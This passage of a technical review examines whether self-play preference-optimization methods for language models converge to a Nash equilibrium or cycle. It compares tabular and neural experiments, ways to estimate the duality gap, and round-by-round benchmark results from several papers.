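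The training schedule can also make a policy look as if it is converging when it isn't. If the step size shrinks to zero, the policy stops wherever it is. For example, 22 multiplicative-weights updates near the centre of the three-response game, with η falling linearly from 1 to 0, turn the policy through about half a circle. The policy slows to a stop, as a converging policy would, but its KL distance from equilibrium grows by about 80%.

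Wu and colleagues' training schedule also limits how far the model moves in each round. They specify 18 training epochs, with a learning-rate warm-up over the first tenth, but start the next round from the model produced by the first epoch. If the schedule covers all 18 epochs, the learning rate is still rising when each round ends, at about 56% of its peak. Results under such a schedule may be stable because each round moves the model so little.

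Replayed data has a more direct effect. In the third DNO round, Tsai and colleagues train on new pairs plus up to 30% of the pairs from the second round and up to 15% of those from the first. For Mistral 7B, this allows about 25,000 old pairs alongside 27,000 new ones. The old pairs keep their original labels and contain responses from earlier policies, so the model learns partly from comparisons that don't reflect its current behaviour.

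Replaying pairs from earlier rounds seems to matter a great deal. In runs that started from a supervised fine-tuned model, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score against GPT-4o after three rounds was 44.9% with replay and 35.0% without it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model no longer trained on the old pairs may return to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalized. Both cycling in the preference game and ordinary forgetting would look like this, and each setting had only one run. In either case, a DNO run that improves steadily may be stable because of replay, which is not part of the theoretical algorithm.

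Changing the prompts between rounds also complicates the comparison. A fixed evaluation set avoids differences in difficulty between rounds, but the third model has also trained on three times as many distinct prompts as the first, and that alone could explain its advantage. One control would be to train a single round on all the prompts, with samples and labels from the starting model. Wang and colleagues ran MPO without self-play on the same number of prompts, and it did much worse than three rounds of self-play in their safety experiment. This suggests that updating the opponent helps, but it does not show that the updates lead to an equilibrium.

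### What a guarantee adds when training stops early

Most users do not need an equilibrium policy. They want a model that is better than the previous one, and three rounds often provide that. There is even a guarantee better suited to this aim. Rosset and colleagues prove, as Tsai and colleagues recount, that an exact multiplicative-weights update satisfies

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ)/η.

Every new policy therefore beats its predecessor, starting with the first round, but the policies can still cycle. In the worked step from the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the new policy beats the old one about 51% of the time even though it is farther from equilibrium and has a larger duality gap. When preferences are cyclic, a series of such wins does not show that the last policy would beat the first.

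A last-iterate theorem rules out endless circling, but it may not constrain the first three rounds. The bound for magnetic mirror descent applies from the first update, although the guaranteed progress is small. Theorems without a convergence rate, such as Orabona's for OMWU or the one for MPO's replaced references, allow any behaviour in those rounds.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much INPO's KL penalty, on which the last-iterate guarantee depends, matters in practice. With a preference model as the judge in training, INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval with the penalty and 41.6% without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, the scores were 37.8% and 36.5%. When a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the labels instead, INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval with the penalty and 35.4% without it.

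The differences are consistent in direction, which suggests a real benefit, but they are small. For comparison, Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw AlpacaEval win rate at up to 1.9 points. The penalty also discourages the model from exploiting the judge's errors, which could explain the benefit even if convergence plays no role.

The guarantee becomes more valuable if training continues. Damping the rotation makes the stopping point less critical, because additional rounds should not undo earlier progress. This can matter even to a developer who trains for at most three rounds at a time. If each run starts from the previous run's model, ten three-round runs add up to thirty rounds, and a drift too small to notice in any one run can accumulate.

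## Tests on small games where the equilibrium can be computed

When a game has only a few responses, researchers can compute the best reply to any policy and measure the duality gap exactly, instead of inferring progress from benchmark scores. Four such tests give enough detail to compare policies stored as tables with neural network policies.

| Test | Responses | Policy | Contexts | Gap measured in | Method that did best |
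|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 or 100 | Table for 10, network for 100 | None | Regularized game | EGPO, in exact tables |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 or 100 | Table for 10, network for 100 | None | Original game | OMWU |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors | 3 | Table | None | Regularized game | EGPO early, Nash Prox later |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, bandit | 100 | Network | Random matrices | Regularized game | Nash Prox |

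Each paper's own method performed best, and its authors had the most reason to tune that method. EGPO is the most informative case because it appears in all four tests, with mixed results.

Two other experiments mainly confirm that the problem is real. Liu and colleagues built a preference game with three responses and found that, among the algorithms they compared, only COMAL's last policy reached the equilibrium. Iterative IPO and SPPO diverged because they amount to multiplicative weights, while methods such as INPO are designed to find a regularized equilibrium. This result depends on the game and the reference policy. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, the regularized and original equilibria are the same, so INPO's exact update would also reach the original equilibrium with small enough steps.

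Wang and colleagues report that classic deep reinforcement learning methods have poor last-iterate convergence even in Kuhn poker, which has three cards, one round of betting and 12 decision points. This is consistent with the rotation seen in tabular settings, but they tested the methods that MPO is meant to replace, so the result is not evidence about whether MPO itself converges on a language model.

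### Exact updates in tables

Zhou and colleagues drew each preference probability at random between 0 and 1 and gave every algorithm the same step size at a given β. With exact updates, EGPO's gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as its theorem predicts. At β = 0.1 they used a step size of η = 0.1, which is about twice the published limit for 10 responses but within the sharper limit of 1/(β + 3), or about 0.32.

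The plain regularized update did nearly as well at larger β. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent predicts this, since all three step sizes are below the theorem's limit of 4β.

EGPO's lead was largest at β = 0.01, which the step sizes explain better than closeness to the original game does. Looking one step ahead changes the distance from equilibrium by an amount proportional to η², where η is the step size, while the penalty reduces it by an amount proportional to ηβ. The benefit of looking ahead therefore depends on η/β, which was 0.2, 2 and 1 at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the three-response game, these settings would make EGPO about 2%, 18% and 9% faster per update than the plain method. Zhou and colleagues call β = 0.01 the hardest case because it is closest to the original game, but they also tested β = 0.001, which is closer.

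An EGPO update takes two gradient steps, so at these settings the plain method would make more progress per gradient step. But EGPO's main strength is that it tolerates large steps, which a comparison at equal step sizes doesn't show. In the three-response game with β = 0.01 and η = 1, EGPO cuts the KL distance a hundredfold in about 90 gradient steps, compared with 3,800 for the plain method at its best step size.

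Nash-MD also converged linearly, but its gap levelled off at a higher value. Part of this difference comes from the implementation. The theoretical algorithm gives the reference a weight of ηβ in the opponent, at most 0.01 in these tests, but Zhou and colleagues used 0.125. For small weights, the KL distance between Nash-MD's fixed point and the regularized equilibrium grows with the square of the weight, so using 0.125 instead of 0.01 raises that distance about 150-fold.

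Online IPO did not converge linearly even in the exact tabular setting, probably because it samples response pairs from the current policy and so barely changes the logits of rare responses.

Chen and colleagues instead drew several random policies with full support and constructed a preference matrix under which every response ties with each of them, which makes those policies equilibria. Their theorem requires a full-support equilibrium, which random games of this size almost never have. Such an equilibrium can exist only if the matrix of win probabilities minus 1/2 is singular, and a random antisymmetric matrix with an even number of rows is almost always invertible. The random games of Zhou and colleagues therefore do not meet the condition, although the older theorem for unique equilibria covers OMWU on those games.

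OMWU's gap decayed linearly on every tabular matrix, and faster when the matrix's smallest positive singular value was larger. The tuned learning rate was 9. Even if this is the optimizer's rate, it corresponds to η = 3.6, well above the theorem's limit of 1. A step this large can still be stable near an equilibrium that spreads probability over many responses, because each win rate then changes only slightly when any one logit changes.

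The regularized methods stopped improving at a level set by β, which was 0.001. With a uniform reference, the gap of the regularized equilibrium in the original game is at most 2β log|Y|, or 0.0046 for 10 responses. The best opponent against that equilibrium therefore wins at most 50.23% of the time, so OMWU's advantage over a fully converged regularized method hardly matters in practice.

### Three methods that failed

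SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge in these tests, although Chen and colleagues tried dozens of step sizes and eight learning rates for the inner loop. They suspect that ten gradient steps per update were too few. Running more steps was impractical because these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long as those without an inner loop.

ONPO is the clearest case because its exact update is the same as OMWU's, so its failure must come from the implementation or the way the results are presented. Chen and colleagues plot only the average policy for methods that they list as having only an average-iterate guarantee, including ONPO. Zhang and colleagues, however, claim a linear rate for ONPO's last policy. The plots don't test this claim, because even if the last policy converged linearly, the error of the uniform average would generally shrink only as 1/T, since the average always includes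 the early policies.

The selected settings for SPPO were η = 0.1 and an inner learning rate of 0.03. From a uniform policy over 10 responses, ten gradient steps would complete only about 6% of the exact update. The loop also stops when a step changes the objective by 10⁻⁵ or less. From the uniform policy, the first step changes it by more than this only if the standard deviation of the win rates is above 0.29, so the loop may often end after a step or two.

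The search chose these small steps for SPPO even though it included much larger ones. The selection rule favoured settings that converged in the most games, so the larger steps evidently did no better. This fits Chen and colleagues' description of the inner optimization as slow and unstable.

The failure of MPO probably has a different cause. The implementation replaced the frozen opponent every 1,000 iterations and used β = 0.001. If the inner problems were solved exactly and η were near 1, as it was at the start of the run, each 1,000-iteration round would be a multiplicative-weights step of size 630. A step that large gives almost all the probability to the best response to the old policy. More inner steps would not fix the problem, because they would bring MPO closer to this unstable update.

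### Networks without contexts

Zhou and colleagues also tested estimated updates and neural networks. The table shows their settings and how many updates it would take to reduce the bound on the gap a hundredfold at EGPO's tabular rate of 1 − ηβ.

| Updates | Policy | Responses | β | η | Updates for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Table | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 23 million |
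| Exact | Table | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 23,000 |
| Exact | Table | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 460 |
| Estimated | Table | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2.3 million |
| Exact | Network | 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 150,000 |
| Estimated | Network | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 46,000 |

The last column is guaranteed only for exact tabular updates. With noise, the expected gap also has a floor, and no theorem applies to the neural network.

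This design does not isolate the effect of the network. At β = 0.01, switching from a table with exact updates to a network with exact updates also changes the number of responses from 10 to 100 and the step size from 0.02 to 0.003. The test that combines a network with estimated updates uses a penalty ten times as strong, which makes the game easier to solve. Zhou and colleagues claim straight-line decay only for tables with exact updates.

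Noise clearly slows convergence in the tabular case. At β = 0.01, the step size for estimated updates was one hundredth of that for exact updates. Each estimated update used 100 samples, so a hundredfold reduction at the guaranteed rate would take about 230 million samples for a game with only 10 responses.

Chen and colleagues report that OMWU still outperformed the other methods when the policy was a neural network, but they claim linear convergence only for tabular policies. The learning rate selected for OMWU with networks was 100, the largest value in the search, so a larger one might have worked better.

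Both papers used a small network with three layers, 10 hidden units and 100 outputs. These games have no prompts, so the input was random noise. If that input stays fixed during a run, the network behaves much like a table of logits. Each response has its own weights in the output layer, so the network can represent any policy, and a gradient step on those weights moves the logits in the same direction as in a table. The earlier layers affect the logits only through the 10 hidden units, so to first order they can change the logits in at most 10 independent directions. The network therefore follows the tabular update in at least 90 of the 100 directions, with the step size scaled by the same factor in each.

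Good results in these tests show that a convergent algorithm can still work with some coupling between responses, but not what happens when training on one prompt changes the answers to another.

### A network with many contexts

The bandit experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues does include this kind of interference. Each context is a random 2×2 matrix Θ with independent standard normal entries, and there are 100 responses. The probability that response y beats y′ is

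P(y ≻ y′ | Θ) = σ(A(y, y′) − A(y′, y)), where A = UΘVᵀ

and U and V are fixed random matrices. A network with three layers and 128 hidden units reads the context and outputs a logit for every response. Each batch contains 128 new contexts. The reference is uniform and β is 0.01.

This is a demanding test because changing the sign of Θ reverses every preference, so a response that usually wins in context Θ usually loses in −Θ, which is equally likely to occur. If the output layer has bias terms, a plain gradient step for context Θ changes the logits in another context Θ′ through that layer by an amount proportional to 1 + h(Θ)·h(Θ′), where h is the output of the last hidden layer. This factor is always positive because the hidden units use ReLU activations, which are never negative. Through the output layer, learning a response in Θ therefore initially promotes it in −Θ too, where it tends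 to lose, so the earlier layers have to learn to tell the two contexts apart.

The results are averages over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox, with an adaptive schedule for its target model, reached lower suboptimality (half the regularized duality gap) than every other method. Online DPO diverged. The suboptimality of every baseline, including EGPO and Online IPO, rose at times during training. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that EGPO's two-step update is not enough to stabilize training with a neural network.

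At nominal periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, Nash Prox's moving-average target gave lower suboptimality than a target that copies the trained policy at fixed intervals. The copied target is closer to the proximal point method in the paper's theory, so the version that departs further from the proof worked better in practice. The adaptive schedule performed about as well as the best fixed rate and was less sensitive to tuning.

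The duality gap can rise for several updates even while a policy converges, so Tiapkin and colleagues go too far when they interpret the temporary increases in suboptimality as direct evidence that Online IPO needs their condition on β to converge. In their rock-paper-scissors experiment, suboptimality rose at times for all the methods, including Nash Prox, whose underlying proximal point method is guaranteed to converge without this condition. Plotting the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium would help settle whether Online IPO needs the condition.

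### Why EGPO helps in some tests but not others

The rock-paper-scissors test uses the same payoffs as the three-response game, a reference policy of (11/18, 1/3, 1/18) and β = 0.01. The regularized equilibrium is about (0.346, 0.318, 0.337). Each method's learning rate falls as 1/√t, starting at 1 for exact gradients. EGPO and Nash Prox were both more stable than Online IPO. EGPO's two-step update was effective early, while Nash Prox did better later.

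The shrinking learning rate can explain this. When the losses are scaled by the penalty strength, as Tiapkin and colleagues describe, linearizing near the equilibrium gives the following changes in distance.

| Update | Learning rate | Online IPO, per update | EGPO, per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.9% farther | 8.1% closer |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.06% closer | 0.21% closer |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.013% closer | 0.014% closer |

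EGPO's lookahead turns an outward spiral into an inward one when steps are large, but it makes almost no difference when they are small, because its effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate. EGPO also needs two gradient evaluations per update, and Tiapkin and colleagues plot progress against gradient evaluations. By that measure, EGPO falls behind Online IPO in the linearized game after about 280 updates. In the same calculation, Online IPO moves outward only for the first 30 or so updates, while the learning rate is above 0.18. The early instability therefore comes from large steps, and smaller ones remove it with no change to β.

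This reconciles the apparently conflicting findings about EGPO, which helps when gradients are accurate enough to allow large steps. In the bandit, each batch covers only 128 of infinitely many contexts, and noisy gradients usually require smaller steps, so looking ahead adds little. If the trial and final steps use different batches, the trial step also predicts changes in the wrong contexts, except to the extent that the network generalizes between them.

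The optimizer may make matters worse. EGPO is equivalent to the theoretical update under plain gradient steps, but the bandit experiment used Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight and averages it over recent steps. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the gradients in that average are about nine steps old on average. EGPO tries to use win rates against the next policy, but old gradients reflect win rates against earlier policies, which tends to increase rotation.

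Nash Prox instead adds damping, which works even at small steps. Its extra penalty raises the total penalty weight in its loss from 0.01 to 0.11, which also reduces noise. When a comparison is decisive, the target in Online IPO's loss is a difference of 50 between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference, while the target in Nash Prox's loss is a difference of about 4.5 between weighted log-ratios. Nash Prox's advantage could therefore come from smaller, less noisy targets as well as from better-behaved game dynamics.

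Tuning may also play a role. Tiapkin and colleagues searched the same five learning rates for all the baselines, but Nash Prox also has a target penalty and an update schedule, and they compared several schedules. They did not report a run with the same network and optimizer but only one fixed context. Such a run would show how much of EGPO's difficulty comes from interference between contexts and how much from noise or Adam.

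## Measuring distance from equilibrium in a language model

Nobody can compute the duality gap of a language model, because it depends on the highest win rate that any response achieves against the policy, and a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. A judge scores only finished responses, so a search cannot discard an opening without trying its continuations. Estimating each response's win rate also takes many comparisons, and the best response differs from prompt to prompt. Game researchers met this obstacle earlier. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the exact calculation barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points and intractable for one with 10¹⁶⁰.

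The gap of the regularized game looks easier, because the best response under the KL penalty has a closed form, which Zhou and colleagues write as π′(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). Substituting it into the payoff replaces the maximum over texts with an average over the reference policy μ:

Gap_β(π) = 2β log E[exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)] + 2β KL(π‖μ) − 1, with y drawn from μ.

A trainer can sample from μ, but at small β the estimate can be far too low if the sample misses responses that dominate the average. Suppose one response always beats the policy and every other response ties with the policy. The winning response dominates the average if its reference probability exceeds exp(−1/(2β)), which is 0.7% at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻²² at β = 0.01. Noise in the win rates can instead make the estimate far too high. Errors with standard deviation s raise it by about s²/β, so an error of 5 percentage points adds 0.025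 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.01.

### A 70% win rate with the largest possible gap

Developers usually report a win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the starting model. Suppose that in the three-response game the reference policy gives A with probability 0.6, and B and C with probability 0.2 each. C beats A, so a policy that always answers C wins 70% of its comparisons with the reference, taking all of those against A and half of those against C. But B beats C every time, so this policy has a duality gap of 1, the largest possible. The equilibrium policy has a gap of zero but wins only 50% of its comparisons, so a run that moved from it to always answering C would look like a 20-point improvement.

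The 70% does establish something about the loser. The best opponent does at least as well as any particular opponent π′, so

Gap(π) ≥ 2P(π′ ≻ π) − 1.

The reference policy therefore has a gap of at least 0.40. Beating a fixed opponent by a wide margin shows that the opponent is far from equilibrium, but doesn't measure how far the winner is from it. In poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a policy very close to equilibrium against an easily exploited one, and the near-equilibrium policy won only about 30% of the reward that a best response would have won.

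Hosseini and colleagues prove bounds on the duality gap, but in their experiments they report win rates against one reference answer per prompt. One of their methods samples N responses and plays the equilibrium of the judge's game among them. On a summarization dataset, its win rate rose from 62.9% at N = 1 to 73.5% at N = 64, which they take as confirmation that more samples bring the policy closer to equilibrium. The win rate can't confirm this, because a method that chose the response most likely to beat the reference answer would probably score higher.

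### What the published comparisons bound

Win rates between trained models are more useful, because a loss to another model gives a lower bound on the losing model's gap. Zhou et al. and Liu et al. both publish tables of these win rates. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) adds a different kind of opponent, a model that answers a prompt and then improves its own answer, and compares it with a model trained by Nash-MD-PG, the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD.

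| Model | Source | Win rate against the starting model | Best opponent's win rate | Gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, stronger penalty | Liu and colleagues | 77.0% | 55.2% (COMAL) | 0.10 |
| INPO, weaker penalty | Liu and colleagues | 73.7% | 51.3% (COMAL) | 0.03 |
| COMAL | Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | None above 50% | 0 |
| Nash-MD, epoch 10 | Zhou and colleagues | 72.9% | 55.4% (EGPO) | 0.11 |
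| MPO, epoch 7 | Zhou and colleagues | 71.9% | 52.1% (EGPO) | 0.04 |
| EGPO, epoch 8 | Zhou and colleagues | 77.4% | None above 50% | 0 |
| Nash-MD-PG | Pásztor and colleagues | 72.1% | 59.4% (improved answers) | 0.19 |

Each bound applies only to the judge used in that experiment, so rows from different papers are not comparable. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, INPO with the stronger penalty did best against the starting model but lost to COMAL and to INPO with the weaker penalty. The pattern in the rock-paper-scissors counterexample therefore also appears in language models, although the ranking against the starting model depends on a difference of only 2.5 points. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a near-even comparison is about 1.8 points, so COMAL's 51.3% is indistinguishable from a tie.

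A bound of zero means only that no model in the table beat the one being measured. Zhou and colleagues picked the two checkpoints of each method with the highest win rates against the reference policy, so the comparison would have left out a checkpoint that scored lower on that measure but could beat EGPO.

Nash-MD-PG aims for the regularized equilibrium, so its row does not prove a failure to converge either. With the β of 0.001 used here, an opponent could beat the policy at that equilibrium 59.4% of the time only if the opponent's KL divergence from the reference were at least 94 nats larger than the policy's. If the actual difference is smaller, the trained model is not at that equilibrium.

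An opponent must also choose its response without seeing the other player's. In a second test by Pásztor and colleagues, their model improved the rival's answer and won 60.0% of comparisons against Nash-MD-PG. This win rate doesn't bound the distance from equilibrium, because an opponent who sees each move can win every round of rock-paper-scissors even against the equilibrium strategy. Seeing the rival's answer added only 0.6 percentage points, which would be surprising in a strongly cyclic game, though the gain may have been small because the model was trained only on its own answers.

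### Tables of all checkpoints

A model that beats the latest version may still lose to earlier ones, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out, so it helps to tabulate the win rates between all the checkpoints of a run. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) explains that if the checkpoints are in training order and each entry is the row's win rate against the column, steady improvement makes every entry below the diagonal exceed 50%. In one of the paper's runs, checkpoints after the 37th lost to those numbered 20 to 26, a reversal that an average score could hide.

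Head-to-head comparisons between checkpoints lose sensitivity near an equilibrium. The policies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) form a perfect cycle in the three-response game. Each beats the next 53.5% of the time, while always giving response C beats the first policy 60% of the time. The margin between two policies shrinks with the product of their distances from equilibrium, whereas the gap shrinks with a single distance. Telling 53.5% from 50% takes about 800 decisive comparisons per pair, or about 150,000 for all pairs of 20 checkpoints. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, uses 200 games per pair, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way.

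Noise also produces cycles. If all checkpoints were equally good and a coin flip decided each pairing, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. *JiangJun* (2023) counts cycles in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and finds most of them at average win rates between 40% and 60%, which is also where most cycles would occur by chance. A cycle count therefore needs to be compared with the number that noise alone would produce.

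For language models, the absence of cycles may be weak evidence about the algorithm. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) measured PairRM, SPPO's judge, on real model outputs and found that only 1.4% of triples were cyclic. The closest Bradley-Terry model differed from PairRM's probabilities by 3.1 points on average. In a game this close to transitive, even multiplicative weights might produce a table without cycles. Cycles could be more common among the good answers that remain late in training, but these figures do not measure those answers separately.

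### Opponents trained to win

Freezing the policy turns the search for its best opponent into ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent's reward is the probability that the judge prefers its response to a fresh sample from the frozen policy. The trained opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on the gap. Poker researchers had earlier used local best response, an approximation that needs less compute and looks only one action ahead, as *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes.

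Timbers and colleagues tested learned opponents in cases where they knew the right answer. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the opponents found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true gap. In a larger poker game, they found only 69% of the gap for a policy that always calls, even though that policy is very simple. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an agent saved after 50,000 training batches but not the same agent after 100,000 or more. The agent was still beatable, as it lost to Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe their opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

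A preference game largely avoids that problem, because an opponent that starts as a copy of the frozen policy wins half its comparisons from the first step. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) initialized its opponents this way. The final score should come from fresh games, such as the million new poker hands that *DREAM* (2020) played after training ended. Bounding the regularized gap instead requires including the KL penalty in the opponent's payoff, both in training and in the final score. Nan and colleagues prove that this gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's regularized payoff exceeds one half.

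Failure to find a winning opponent doesn't prove that the gap is small, but it is stronger evidence if the same procedure easily beats an earlier checkpoint with a known weakness. A win also needs checking. Timbers and colleagues' Go opponent beat a strong agent by exploiting an error in how the agent valued the end of the game, and human players would have scored those games as wins for the agent. An opponent of a language model might similarly learn to exploit the judge, so a second judge should score the same responses.

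Nobody appears to have published this test for a model trained by self-play on preferences. The closest experiment is in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a social game. The smaller model did badly at first but began to exploit the larger one after roughly 50 training steps. If preference games are similar, the test would take far less compute than the training run it checks.

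### Best-of-n opponents and movement between checkpoints

Best-of-n sampling provides an opponent without any training. It draws n responses, estimates each one's win rate against the frozen policy, and plays the best. This can show that the policy loses to a response it already produces, but it misses rare responses that a trained opponent might find. The guarantee that Hosseini and colleagues prove for their sampling methods requires at least 4 log(2/ε)/p samples, where ε is the judge's error and p is the smallest response probability. Even if p is the probability of a fairly typical 100-token response, with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, and ε = 0.05, this is about 8 × 10²² samples.

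Using the same comparisons to choose a response and to score it inflates the score, as it does with SPPO's training pairs. Suppose that 64 candidates all tie with the policy and the judge compares each with 10 opposing responses. The best candidate will win about 85% of its comparisons by luck, so the estimated gap will be about 0.7 when the true gap is zero. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how far opponents can exploit language models in matching pennies. It avoids this inflation by using half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it. One of its estimated gains was slightly below zero, which is impossible when the same replies are used for both.

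The KL divergence between successive checkpoints takes even less compute, but it measures how far the policy moved, not how close it is to equilibrium. For a small step of multiplicative weights, it is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates among the responses the policy currently gives, so a response that would beat the policy but almost never appears contributes almost nothing. With η = 1, one update moves the policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) by 0.0025 nats and the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by 0.0047, although the first is much further from equilibrium, with a gap of 0.97 compared with 0.20.

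### Explaining a flat or oscillating curve

A win-rate curve that levels off has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different in a follow-up experiment.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Convergence | Runs from different starting policies, with the same reference, end at nearly the same policy |
| Annealed step size | The policy moves on when training continues at an earlier, constant step size |
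| Tight KL penalty | An opponent trained without the penalty wins clearly, while one that pays it gains nothing |
| Saturated judge | Late checkpoints tie under the training judge, but people or a second judge still tell them apart |
| Lost diversity | Sampled pairs are near-duplicates, and an opponent that starts from the reference wins where one that starts from the current policy does not |

Under a tight penalty, a policy can converge exactly to the regularized equilibrium and still have a large gap in the original game. Low diversity is not a fault if one response beats all the others.

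A second judge adds its own uncertainty, so several judges that had no part in training are better than one. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* compared one of its models with a Nash-MD baseline under three such judges, and the model won 70.8%, 57.7% and 49.2% of the comparisons.

Oscillation has fewer likely causes.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
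| Rotation | Checkpoints beat one another in a consistent cyclic order, and halving the step size roughly doubles the updates per cycle |
| Sampling noise | The swings shrink with more comparisons, or fall in different rounds when training repeats with a new random seed |
| Changed prompts | The swings follow the prompt schedule at any step size and vanish when every round uses the same prompts |

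The COMAL experiments show how these causes can overlap. Liu and colleagues split their prompts into six subsets and used one per update, so a swing that repeats every six updates would suggest that the prompts caused it rather than the game. When they replaced COMAL's reference policy, they also cut the step size η to a fifth of its previous value, and either change could explain what followed. A control run with the smaller step size and the old reference policy would separate the two effects.

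They suspect that INPO's late decline against a fixed pool of models means that it had started to converge, overfit or both. Convergence can lower the win rate against a fixed opponent. In the three-response game, moving from "always C" to the equilibrium lowers the win rate against the reference from 70% to 50%. Training a separate opponent against each of two checkpoints, one from before the decline and one from after, would show which checkpoint is easier to beat.

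## Round-by-round results reported for language models

Published scores for self-play on language models mostly rise from round to round. None of the experiments below measured a duality gap, so the scores can show at most whether a model kept improving, levelled off, oscillated or changed by no more than noise. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, and the other score sequences also lack any measure of variation between runs.

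| Method | Source | Model | Evaluation | Length | What the scores show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, safety | Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | Separate cost model, GPT-4o | 3 rounds | Improvement that slows down |
| MPO, general | Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Six benchmarks | 4 rounds | Small gain in round 1, then nothing beyond noise |
| SPPO | Wu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 rounds | Improvement |
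| EGPO | Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Training judge | 10 epochs | Improvement, then stabilization |
| MPO | Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Training judge | 10 epochs | Flat, one jump, then decline |
| DNO | Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 3 rounds | Improvement |
| DNO, Mistral Large as annotator | Tsai and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 3 rounds | Gain in round 1, then nothing beyond noise |
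| INPO | Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B | Training judge | 42 updates | Improvement, then decline |
| COMAL | Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B | Training judge | 42 updates | Improvement for longer than INPO |
| Nash Prox | Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Final model | A win over its rivals, but no trace |

### MPO's safety scores and benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on prompts from two safety datasets and scored its answers with a cost model that was not used in training. Lower costs mean safer answers. MPO-RT is a variant that puts the KL penalty in the reward instead of the loss.

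| Method and dataset | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.37 | −3.76 | −8.96 | −11.38 |
| MPO, HH-Harmless | 11.33 | 4.93 | −0.87 | −3.86 |
| MPO-RT, PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.37 | 4.36 | 0.83 | −4.81 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, MPO lowers the cost by 10.1 points in the first round, 5.2 in the second and 2.4 in the third, so each reduction is about half the previous one. Linear convergence would produce this pattern, but so would a shrinking learning rate. The experiment used a cosine schedule. If it covers the whole run, the first round gets about 61% of the learning rate summed over all training steps, the second 33% and the third 6%.

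GPT-4o also compared each round's model with the starting model. It preferred the trained model on 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% of questions after rounds one, two and three, and the starting model on 21.7%, 10.8% and 9.6%. These percentages correspond to 83 questions, so the last round added eight wins. Counting ties as half a win, the score rose from 79.5% to 84.9% in that round, an increase of about one standard error if the two evaluations are independent.

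The improvement over the starting model is far too large to be noise, but it is weak evidence about convergence because safety is an easy case. Wang and colleagues chose it as a single, well-defined dimension, and even multiplicative weights converges when one kind of answer beats all the others.

Their Llama-3-8B experiment covers more varied skills. The average over six benchmarks went from 33.16 to 33.75, 33.72, 33.84 and 33.95 in four rounds, so three-quarters of the gain came in the first. With typical test-set sizes, the standard error of this average is about half a point, which is more than the 0.20 points gained over the last three rounds. Within the average, the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose from 48.5 to 51.4, while the score on MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

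Scores on a second benchmark, MixEval-Hard, improved in every round. These tests can show whether preference training damages a model's abilities, but they have fixed correct answers and no opponent, so they do not measure how well the model plays the preference game.

### Equivalent algorithms with different curves

Wang and colleagues describe MPO-RT as theoretically equivalent to MPO, but its curve has the opposite shape, with cost reductions that grow from 2.0 points to 3.5 and then 5.6. After three rounds, it is only slightly better than MPO trained without self-play on the same number of prompts (−4.81 against −4.18). MPO-RT also used a penalty coefficient one-tenth as large, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, one cannot infer a convergence rate from the shape of such a curve.

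With exact updates, SPPO and iterative IPO both follow multiplicative weights and would take the same path. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, SPPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 17.1% before training to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% over three rounds, while iterative IPO scored 23.8%, then fell to 21.1% and 20.1%. The difference must come from how each method estimates win rates and approximates the update, so neither trend is evidence of whether multiplicative weights converges or drifts outward on language models.

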